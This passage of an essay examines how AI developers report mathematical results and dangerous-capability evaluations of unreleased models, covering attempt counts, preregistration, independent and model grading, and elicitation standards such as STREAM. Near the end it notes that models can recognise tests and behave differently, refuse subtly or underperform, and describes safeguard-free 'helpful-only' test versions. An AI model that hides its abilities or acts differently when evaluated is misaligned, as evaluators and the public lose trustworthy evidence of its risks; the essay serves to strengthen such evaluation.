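Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, with ten attempts and two correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The developer then averages these estimates over all the tasks, so that success on easy tasks doesn't obscure the impossible ones. Publishing the number of successes for each task would be even better, because readers could then calculate the measure they need.

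### Counting the problems that stayed unsolved

Developers can also choose which problems to report. In August 2026, Bloom's site listed 652 open Erdős problems. A system that solves 1% of such problems and attempts 700 will solve about seven. If the developer announces only those seven, the results will look the same to readers as those of a system that attempted ten and solved seven.

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, argued in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that most public evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not" (*Mathematics in the age of AI*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao adds that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the compute, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

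OpenAI's August 1, 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, then said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This admission was useful, but readers still didn't know how many other problems OpenAI had tried.

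In that announcement, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's wording gives this as the total for all ten results, though Willison took it to be the cost of each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra's actual prices were about twice Sol's, which would double the figure. More importantly, the figure appears to cover only the problems that the model solved.

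Leaving out failed attempts can make a result look much cheaper than it was. In the official benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Someone reporting only the successes could have said that AI had settled two significant open problems for $465. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, which is still cheap for a result worth a paper in a good journal.

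OpenAI did much better in October, when it released several hundred more results from an unreleased model. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Knowing the number of problems lets readers calculate a success rate once they decide what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The success rate is therefore about 9% if every group counts, 6% if only full solutions count and 4% if only results with a complete Lean proof count.

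Leech and colleagues also estimate that each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 per full solution. Epoch AI's $10,000 is in that range, but the range is too wide for the agreement to mean much. The two sets of problems also differ, and Epoch AI required a Lean proof, which can add a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalise.

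### Registering the list beforehand

OpenAI gave the October denominator when it released the results. A stronger practice, common in medicine and psychology, is preregistration, in which researchers put their plan on record before they collect data. A developer would publish its list of problems, the checkpoint, the budget for each problem and the definition of success, then run the system and report every outcome. It could not then drop problems because the model had failed on them, or decide afterwards that a special case had been the goal.

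A claim should define success as carefully as it lists the problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some problems had several parts or versions, and the system had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Someone advertising the project could truthfully report either nine or four successes.

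FrontierMath Erdős is close to a preregistered test. Bloom chose the conjectures for their difficulty and interest before any model attempted them, the rules allow one attempt within a fixed budget, and Epoch AI reports the result for every model on all 68. One case shows why fixed rules are useful. GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture, the oldest of Erdős's problems in the set, during the official run. Astra's prices were not public when the run began, and when Epoch AI later applied them, it found that the solution had cost $405. This was over the $300 limit, so Epoch AI left the solution out of the score.

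Epoch AI then made many further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and raised the total to five conjectures solved. It reported these results separately and kept the official score at 2 of 68, or 3%. All the attempts cost over $220,000, and the three additional solutions cost an average of about $67,000 each. The 3% score can be compared with other models' scores, while the total of five indicates what the model might do for someone willing to pay far more.

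Developers could still game preregistration by choosing easy problems. Bloom points out that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. It helps if someone else picks the problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does this with batches of ten research problems that the contributors have solved but never posted online. For the first batch, in February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts by its own model and judged at least five likely to be correct. For the second, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had experts referee the solutions.

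In that second batch, at least one system produced a passing solution for seven of the ten problems. That count combines the results of four systems, much like a pass@4, so any one system may not have solved all seven. Tao puts the cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

A company could also run its model in secret first and then register only the problems it had already solved. Preregistration can't prevent this unless outsiders can confirm that there were no earlier runs, which requires tamper-evident records. Rivals could also use a public list of targets to see what a company is working on. To avoid this, the company could deposit the list with a third party, or publish a code that lets others check later that the list hasn't changed, and reveal the list when the results are ready.

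### What happened to o3's FrontierMath score

OpenAI gave sample and token counts for o3's ARC-AGI scores but described its FrontierMath result much more loosely. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said on a livestream in December 2024 that existing models scored below 2% and that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as BusinessGhana reported. Listeners could tell from this that the compute budget was large, but not how large. The results OpenAI published that month also included a lower-bound score, so an attentive reader could have seen that 25% was the top of a range.

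A few weeks later, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch AI received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

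A developer that has the answers to a test can still report an honest score, but it could also train on the problems or choose a scaffold and budget that happen to suit those problems, and outsiders would find either hard to detect. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's report was accurate but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the reserved problems.

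Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released o3 in April 2025, but the checkpoint and test-time budget had changed since OpenAI's test, and perhaps the scaffold had too. Epoch AI also used a newer set of 290 problems, whereas OpenAI may have used an older set of 180.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the new set contained all the old problems and o3 had failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored about 16%. Epoch AI's 10% is only about 29 correct answers. The checkpoint, the budget or the scaffold must account for the rest, unless Epoch AI had removed many of the problems that o3 solved in December.

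OpenAI's explanation involved both the checkpoint and the budget. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology. That is plausible and agrees with what OpenAI told ARC Prize, but it leaves unclear how much of the drop came from each change. This matters because a customer willing to pay could in principle have got the December performance back if the budget was responsible, but not if the checkpoint was.

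Four tests, running both checkpoints with both budgets on the same problems, could have settled the question. Outsiders could run only one of the four because they could query only the released model, and only with the budgets OpenAI offered. A sentence in December giving the checkpoint's name and the number of tokens and attempts would have prevented much of the confusion.

The old scores have since also become hard to use because Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so o3's results and today's come from materially different tests. The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version's main set and 88% on its hardest tier, and later models have scored higher. Epoch AI produced those scores itself, using a standard scaffold.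 OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, which Epoch AI now discloses on the results page.

### Do budgets give away trade secrets?

Developers have some reason to keep these details private. Token counts and running times together show how fast a model runs, which gives clues about its size and hardware. Rivals can learn from the cost of a result how much they would need to spend to match it. The selection rule may be the most sensitive detail, since a good way of picking the right answer out of a thousand could be the main advance behind a result. If the ability is dangerous, attackers could also learn from a published budget how much money they would need.

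Disclosing compute often seems to do little commercial harm. OpenAI let ARC Prize publish sample and token counts for the o3 preview, and nobody seems to have copied o3 as a result. In December 2024 ARC Prize did not give the cost of the high-budget run, but it did say that the run used about 172 times as much compute as the low-budget one. Multiplying the low-budget cost of $6,677 by 172 gives about $1.1 million for the public puzzles. The token counts imply about half that at the original price. Readers could therefore already estimate the cost to within about a factor of two, so withholding it protected little.

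Reporting costs in ranges would address most of the remaining concern. A developer could give the cost per task in bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as $10 to $100 or $100 to $1,000. The two ARC-AGI runs, at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, would fall two bands apart, so readers would not confuse them. OpenAI has already given a rough range for one result. In September 2026, it announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even that vague figure shows that this was a very different kind of effort from the October results, which cost perhaps a few hundred dollars each.

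Cost bands are too coarse for close comparisons. Two systems in the same band can differ in cost almost tenfold, which is enough to decide which one tops a leaderboard. A band like $100 to $1,000 would also have hidden why Epoch AI excluded the $405 solution. A developer that claims to have beaten a rival should therefore give exact budgets or let an outsider run both systems under the same limits.

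A cost range for the successful run is of little use without the number of runs. A company could make a thousand attempts at $50 each and report that the winning one cost "$10 to $100". The range should cover total spending on the whole list of problems, including failures and tuning. The claim should also give the exact number of attempts and problems, since disclosing them reveals far less about how a model works than disclosing its speed or selection method.

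If a developer considers even this too sensitive, it can show the details to a few people in confidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes this for evidence that would be risky to publish. A confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the public would get a summary of the methods and results, along with the reasons for withholding anything. A company could use the same arrangement for a selection rule it regards as its main advantage.

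A developer that discloses neither a compute range nor the number of attempts can still claim that its system did something once, but it has not given readers grounds to believe that the system does it reliably or with little compute. Omitting these details is worse when the claim is that a model cannot do something, because almost any model can be made to fail by limiting its compute or attempts enough.

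## Who should grade the answers?

A full count of attempts is no use if the grader marks wrong answers as right. A program can grade a numerical answer or a Lean proof, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can tell a harmless gap from a fatal one. When the model is unreleased, its developer often chooses that reader.

### The 2025 Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 by solving five problems completely. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, whose announcement Willison quotes, three former IMO medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs independently and settled the score once all three agreed. DeepMind instead gave its answers to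 the IMO's own coordinators, who mark the students' work. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming DeepMind's score.

Coordinators follow an official marking guideline, which sets out what partial arguments are worth. The online discussion *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains why they need one. A clean proof along the expected lines is quick to mark, but with a messy or unusual one, coordinators have to decide how big a gap is and how many points it costs, consistently for every contestant.

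The minimum score for a gold medal in 2025 was 35, Scientific American reported. OpenAI's model had no solution to the sixth problem, so it needed full marks on the other five, and losing a single point would have meant silver. Thang Luong, a DeepMind researcher, objected that nobody had graded OpenAI's proofs on the official guidelines and that outsiders therefore couldn't verify the gold, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* The objection was sound, even though Luong worked for a rival. Suppose each proof had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the medallists had missed but the coordinators would have found. The chance of all five proofs keeping full marks would then be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

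The objection weakens the claim to a medal more than the claim about capability, since a model that scores 34 is about as good at mathematics as one that scores 35. OpenAI also published its five proofs, so anyone could check them for an error that would lose a point. Jiang (2025) opened an online thread titled *openai claiming gold medal results*, and another mathematician linked to the proofs there within an hour. Later work with public models made the score more plausible. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had models check and rewrite their own proofs and reported solving five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

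The companies also disagreed about when they should have announced their results. OpenAI posted its result, graded by its own panel, on Saturday, July 19, the day of the closing ceremony. DeepMind waited until Monday to announce its official result, when Luong and Lockhart (2025) published *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the IMO's board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had been in touch with only one IMO organiser, who had asked it to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had. Both accounts could be true if the board's request never reached OpenAI.

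Official grading was also limited, because the coordinators certified only the written solutions. The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, quotes a statement from Dolinar that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute, any human involvement, and whether the results can be reproduced. The coordinators would have given the same marks if a thousand copies of the model had worked on each problem and a mathematician had picked the best attempt. The wording of a prompt can matter too. One contributor to the coordinator's discussion would call it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem contained the number 6, presumably because 6 is part of the answer.

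An official grade therefore covers only the answers, not the method used to produce them. To support a claim about the method, a company has to disclose how much compute and how many attempts it used, or let someone else run the model.

### First Proof

First Proof released its first batch of ten research problems on February 5, 2026. The problems were lemmas (small theorems that help to prove larger ones) that came from the eleven organisers' own unreleased papers. The organisers posted their proofs only in encrypted form, so that neither people nor models could look them up, and revealed them on February 14. But Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth lemma already existed and that a proof sketch for the first had been on its author's website.

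OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts as the solutions came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the count to five and said that its proof of the second problem was probably wrong, citing First Proof's commentary and analysis by outsiders. A month later, in mid-March, Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the five still appeared correct. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, seemed to have solved six, although experts disagreed about one. First Proof did not grade the first batch, so all these counts rest on informal consensus.

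The five solutions are also weaker evidence of the model's ability than they seem. OpenAI disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked the model to expand proofs after expert feedback, and picked the best of several attempts at some problems. The model was also still in training that week. It solved two problems at first, and OpenAI estimated that it solved at least three more as training went on. The five solutions therefore came from more than one checkpoint, and OpenAI didn't show that any single checkpoint could solve all five.

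OpenAI and Google together solved about eight of the ten problems, at least partially. The best public models solved two in the organisers' own tests, and outsiders who built scaffolds around such models added only one more. Howlett suggests that the companies might have had better models, better scaffolds or undisclosed human help. Mathematicians could not tell which from the finished proofs, however closely they read them.

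In the second batch, which the organisers ran themselves in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave each system 24 hours, with no human help, and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees read each one, and the editors then gave it one of four grades:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
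|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two grades counted as a pass. ProofCouncil, a scaffold from an academic team, passed on six problems and produced nothing on another because of errors in OpenAI's API. The organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's total at "six or seven".

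The third batch followed in October. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had answered nine of ten problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores as four for MerLean (an academic scaffold), three for Anthropic's Siege (which runs on Claude Opus 5.5) and none for Humanize (which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3). A fourth batch is due in January 2027.

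Outsiders can learn far more about the systems from these later batches than from the February count, but the batches cover only systems built on public models. The internal model that OpenAI used in February would not have been eligible in June. Abouzaid told Howlett that First Proof would need to run any model that wasn't public, "because otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing". A developer could meet that condition by giving the organisers temporary access to an unreleased model.

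### A grading protocol

A developer should settle the rubric before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise its graders can decide, after reading a promising but flawed answer, that the gap was small. Under First Proof's June rubric, a solution needed only minor revisions and passed if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair its errors without anyone checking the repair. Otherwise it needed major revisions and failed. The editors gave referees this test after some asked where the line between minor and major revisions was, so it would have been better to include it from the start.

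A clear rubric can also restrain a grader who has good reason to be annoyed. One June problem was a variant of a conjecture that the geometer Richard Schwartz had recently proved. The UCLA system's solution closely followed Schwartz's arguments and even reused his labels T, B, D and H, without citing his paper. A referee, evidently Schwartz, called the omission "pretty shocking". The solution still passed because, under the rubric, poor citation could not lower a correct proof's grade below minor revisions.

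In October the organisers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so faults in exposition or attribution stayed visible without affecting the main result. GPT-6 Astra's citations were adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The new rubric also gave wrong proofs negative marks and blanks zero, because a wrong proof wastes its readers' time. Siege submitted nothing on five problems and was correct on three of the other five. Under the old rules it would have had no reason to leave problems blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against pooling the June and October results into one success rate. The same caution applies to First Proof's own announcement that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each gained two problems since June, particularly as ProofCouncil rose from six passes to nine, a gain of three.

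Graders also need to be independent of the developer and expert in the right field. Former medallists are well qualified to mark Olympiad problems, but a good mathematician may be unable to check a research proof from another area. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about a random process cited a real result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning with exceptions of total size zero. The error invalidated the proof, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to spot it. On another problem, the same system cited a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributing it to a paper that does not contain it.

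Complete financial independence is hard to achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated to First Proof, and in June some of their money helped fund referees' research. The organisers limited the risk by accepting only unrestricted donations, paying none of the money to the editorial board, and having people who contributed problems promise not to work for AI companies for several months. A developer that recruits its own panel should at least publish the graders' names, how it chose them and what it paid them.

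Blinding protects against non-financial bias, such as admiration for a famous model. First Proof gave the systems random animal names, so a referee knew a solution only as the work of "Badger" or "Ocelot". OpenAI's Olympiad grading was blind too, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. But hiding a name achieves little if every proof comes from the same model. OpenAI's Olympiad proofs were also written in an odd style that a grader might recognise. A developer testing one unreleased model could mix its answers with those of older models and people, and put them all in a common format.

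When graders disagree, the developer should publish their separate verdicts. OpenAI required its three medallists to agree, but a final consensus can hide an early vote of two to one. In June, First Proof published every referee report along with the editors' decisions. Readers can see, for example, that the referees argued over whether to reject ProofCouncil's eighth solution or ask for major revisions. They thought its unproved central step was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

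The developer should also release every answer, including those it believes are wrong. OpenAI did this in February by publishing all ten attempts, and First Proof releases the systems' logs as well. Rejected answers help readers judge how strict the graders were and how often the system presents a wrong answer as correct. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said of the first batch that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" alongside their successes.

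Finally, someone has to correct the record when a reader finds a mistake. OpenAI keeps a public history of changes to its October release of 722 papers. About half of these were unverified when they came out, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. The low rate of seventeen corrections in 722 papers may mean only that few people had read them closely. Whoever corrects the papers should also update the headline number, as OpenAI did when it lowered its count of First Proof solutions from six to five.

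### When the grader is a model

Expert grading is slow. At First Proof's June meeting, 30 specialists spent two days refereeing 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, refereeing OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 1,100 days of expert time, so developers will give much of this work to models.

A model grader can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, and a developer should report how often it makes each. Suppose a system really solves 10 of 100 problems, and the grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. It will accept 9 correct proofs and 18 wrong ones, and the developer will announce a success rate of 27%. Readers who know both error rates can undo the damage:

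true rate = (reported rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

In the example this is (0.27 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar problems and answers. A grader that does well on Olympiad proofs may do much worse on research.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test of model graders from First Proof's June solutions. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure on this test because a grader that rejected everything would be right on 13 of the 16, or 81%. The sample is also too small to measure either error rate well. Even a grader with a perfect score could, at the 95% confidence level, wrongly accept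 up to about 21% of flawed proofs and wrongly reject up to about 63% of correct ones. Excluding the proofs that divided the referees probably also makes graders look better, since those are the hardest to judge.

The test's graders can search the web, but they may not visit First Proof's website or GitHub, where the referee reports are public. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that found the official verdict could grade a proof accurately without understanding it. The test's developers check which sites the graders visited.

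*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) publishes the human evaluation of each anonymised entry to a mathematics contest next to evaluations by Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with and without a special grading pipeline. Readers can count the disagreements and see whether the pipeline or the choice of model made the difference. A developer that uses a private grader could publish the same comparison without releasing the grader.

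What the grading model was asked to check also matters. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a system that attempted First Proof's third batch. A second language model graded its results by comparing them with the published answers. The paper states that this model compared statements and did not review proofs. A system can reach the right statement by a bad argument, so these grades are not comparable to the referees' scores.

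Using one model both to choose an answer and to grade it is worse still. A developer might have its system make 64 attempts at a proof it cannot produce, then submit any attempt that the grader accepts. If the grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs, independently each time, there is a 96% chance that it will accept at least one. Giving that proof to the same grader again would confirm the mistake. A different model from the same company may not help much, because models with similar training can miss the same errors. The final grade should come from a grader that had no part in training the system or selecting its answers.

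The developer should name the grading model, publish its instructions, and have human experts regrade a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected answers. If experts check just 60 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no mistakes, readers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all accepted answers are wrong. At First Proof's pace, that would take about 90 days of expert time instead of 1,100.

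## What would show that an unreleased model cannot do something?

When a developer claims that its model cannot help someone build a weapon, its evidence is that the model failed in tests. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, a small budget or safeguards that made it refuse. A single success would refute the claim, but if the model is unreleased, only the developer and its invited testers can look for one.

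How much a failure proves depends on how likely a capable model would have been to fail the same test. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the testing was so careless that a capable model would have failed 40% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 29%. If the testers worked hard enough that a capable model would have failed only 5% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 5%. The published result is the same in both cases, so readers need to know how hard the testers tried.

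### No successes in 300 attempts

If a model attempts a dangerous task 300 times and fails every time, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is p, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. For other numbers of attempts, if all of them fail, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

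A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts on average has a 74% chance of failing 300 attempts in a row, yet it would succeed about ten times in 10,000 uses. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. That is cheap for short questions, but it could cost $900,000 for a single task at the $300 per attempt that Epoch AI allowed on its Erdős benchmark. No number of failures brings the limit to zero, so it is more honest to report "less than 1% of the time with this setup" than "cannot".

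The 1% figure also depends on four assumptions:

- The attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the 300 attempts were ten at each of 30 tasks, and the model either can or cannot do a given task, the testers really have 30 observations. Up to about 10% of such tasks could then be within the model's reach.
- The test tasks resemble what an attacker would try.
- The grader recognises every success. If it rejects 30% of real successes, the limit rises to about 1.4%.
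- Later users will have the same setup as the testers.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold. An attacker with a better scaffold is using a different system, so the 300 failures put no upper bound on its success rate.

Testers can partly make up for the shortage of attempts by using an easier task that the dangerous one depends on. A model that cannot spot mistakes in a written description of an experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through a real one. Anthropic similarly argued that a model without the skills needed for a set of hacking challenges was unlikely to carry out attacks or give experts much help. This reasoning works only while the model does badly on the easier task.

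Developers don't always acknowledge when a test has become too easy to rule out a dangerous capability. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company called its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said they scored below the threshold on that test and did not mention its earlier assessment.

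### What the report must show

A report that claims a model cannot do something should describe how testers tried to elicit the ability and what tools the model had, give results with safeguards switched off, and compare the model with skilled people. It should also state what score would have changed the conclusion and explain how the scores relate to the risk.

Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. On some tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman complains that it didn't explain why. He also describes Meta's hacking tests, where other researchers used better elicitation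 to raise one set of scores from 5% to 100%. He thinks the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test could not support it.

Elicitation also includes the number of attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries (a pass@10 rule), reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. The rule is sensible for a claim of inability, although a model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten tries about a third of the time.

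A report can show that the testers tried hard by describing how the score changed as they worked. If the last few improvements to the prompt and scaffold each raised the score, more work might have raised it further. If a long series of changes made no difference, the failure is more likely to reflect a limit of the model. The report should also list the tools the model had, because an attacker will have web search and ordinary software. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges without being allowed to use the internet, so that score may understate what it could do.

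Testing with safeguards on mostly measures whether the model refuses. Developers therefore make "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic used one for much of the biology testing in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, the safety report published with the model in September 2026. That version came from an earlier checkpoint and still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks.

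Removing safeguards can also make a model less capable. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them. Anthropic thought that some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in scientific judgement might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, which lacks safeguards. This matters because the company cited poor judgement as a reason for concluding that the model was not too dangerous. A developer should test both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty to check that the one without safeguards is not weaker overall. It must also state which version produced each result. The summary in the Mythos 5.1 card attributes all the evaluations to the final checkpoint, but the description of methods a few pages later includes red-teaming and other tests on an earlier checkpoint.

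Human scores help readers judge whether a model's score is high or low. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology that include images. The experts who took the test averaged 0.221.

The developer should also say in advance which scores would count as evidence of danger, because it could otherwise set the limit just above the model's score after seeing the result. McCaslin and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer registers a limit of 60%, the average for science undergraduates, on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has that skill and would call for further tests.

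Finally, the report needs to connect the scores to the harm. A reader should be able to follow the reasoning from "the model failed these questions" to "a small group of novices could not use it to make a dangerous virus", and see which step is weakest.

### Three reporting standards

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", covers most of these points. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability.

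| Group | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; any scores that would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For a grading model: which model, how it graded and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
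| Elicitation (3) | The exact versions tested; the safeguards active during testing; the elicitation techniques |
| Performance (3) | Typical and best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and how the testers got their best performance. If not: the reason, and another point of comparison |
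| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have falsified it, and whether the developer registered this beforehand; predictions about near-future models; the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment; notable disagreements |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, so a test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet only 23. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The information must appear in the model report itself, because readers may not find a human baseline that is only in an earlier paper. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body adds a statement to the report.

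The interpretation group is the most useful for judging claims that a model cannot do something. The time allowed for interpretation can show that staff had only a day or two to look for mistakes before a launch. A record of disagreements shows whether the stated conclusion was a close decision.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade how tests are reported, so a developer can earn full marks by describing a poor test thoroughly, and a high score does not mean that the model is safe. They also do not consider the first version sufficient for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous uses, or for uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. The most important evidence about advanced weapons now often comes from these two methods.

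In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice on running automated tests. It recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on, describe any attempts to bypass them, and keep complete logs of both the model's work and the grader's. Evaluators should also read the transcripts of failed attempts, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions, put a correct answer in the wrong format or refused so subtly that the total score doesn't reveal it. Errors in setting up or running the model can also lower scores, so the Network suggests comparing early results with published ones. Models can now often recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes failure in a test weaker evidence that a model would fail in use.

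As a starting point for elicitation, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune the setup and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a 100-question test, that might leave 25 questions for the final score. If the model fails all 25, its success rate on such questions could still be as high as 11%. Testers who want to rule out rare successes therefore need far more questions than they would for an ordinary comparison of models.

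The Network's advice does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not help an evaluator decide whether a score of 30% means that a model is safe. It also excludes red-teaming, uplift studies and expert assessments.

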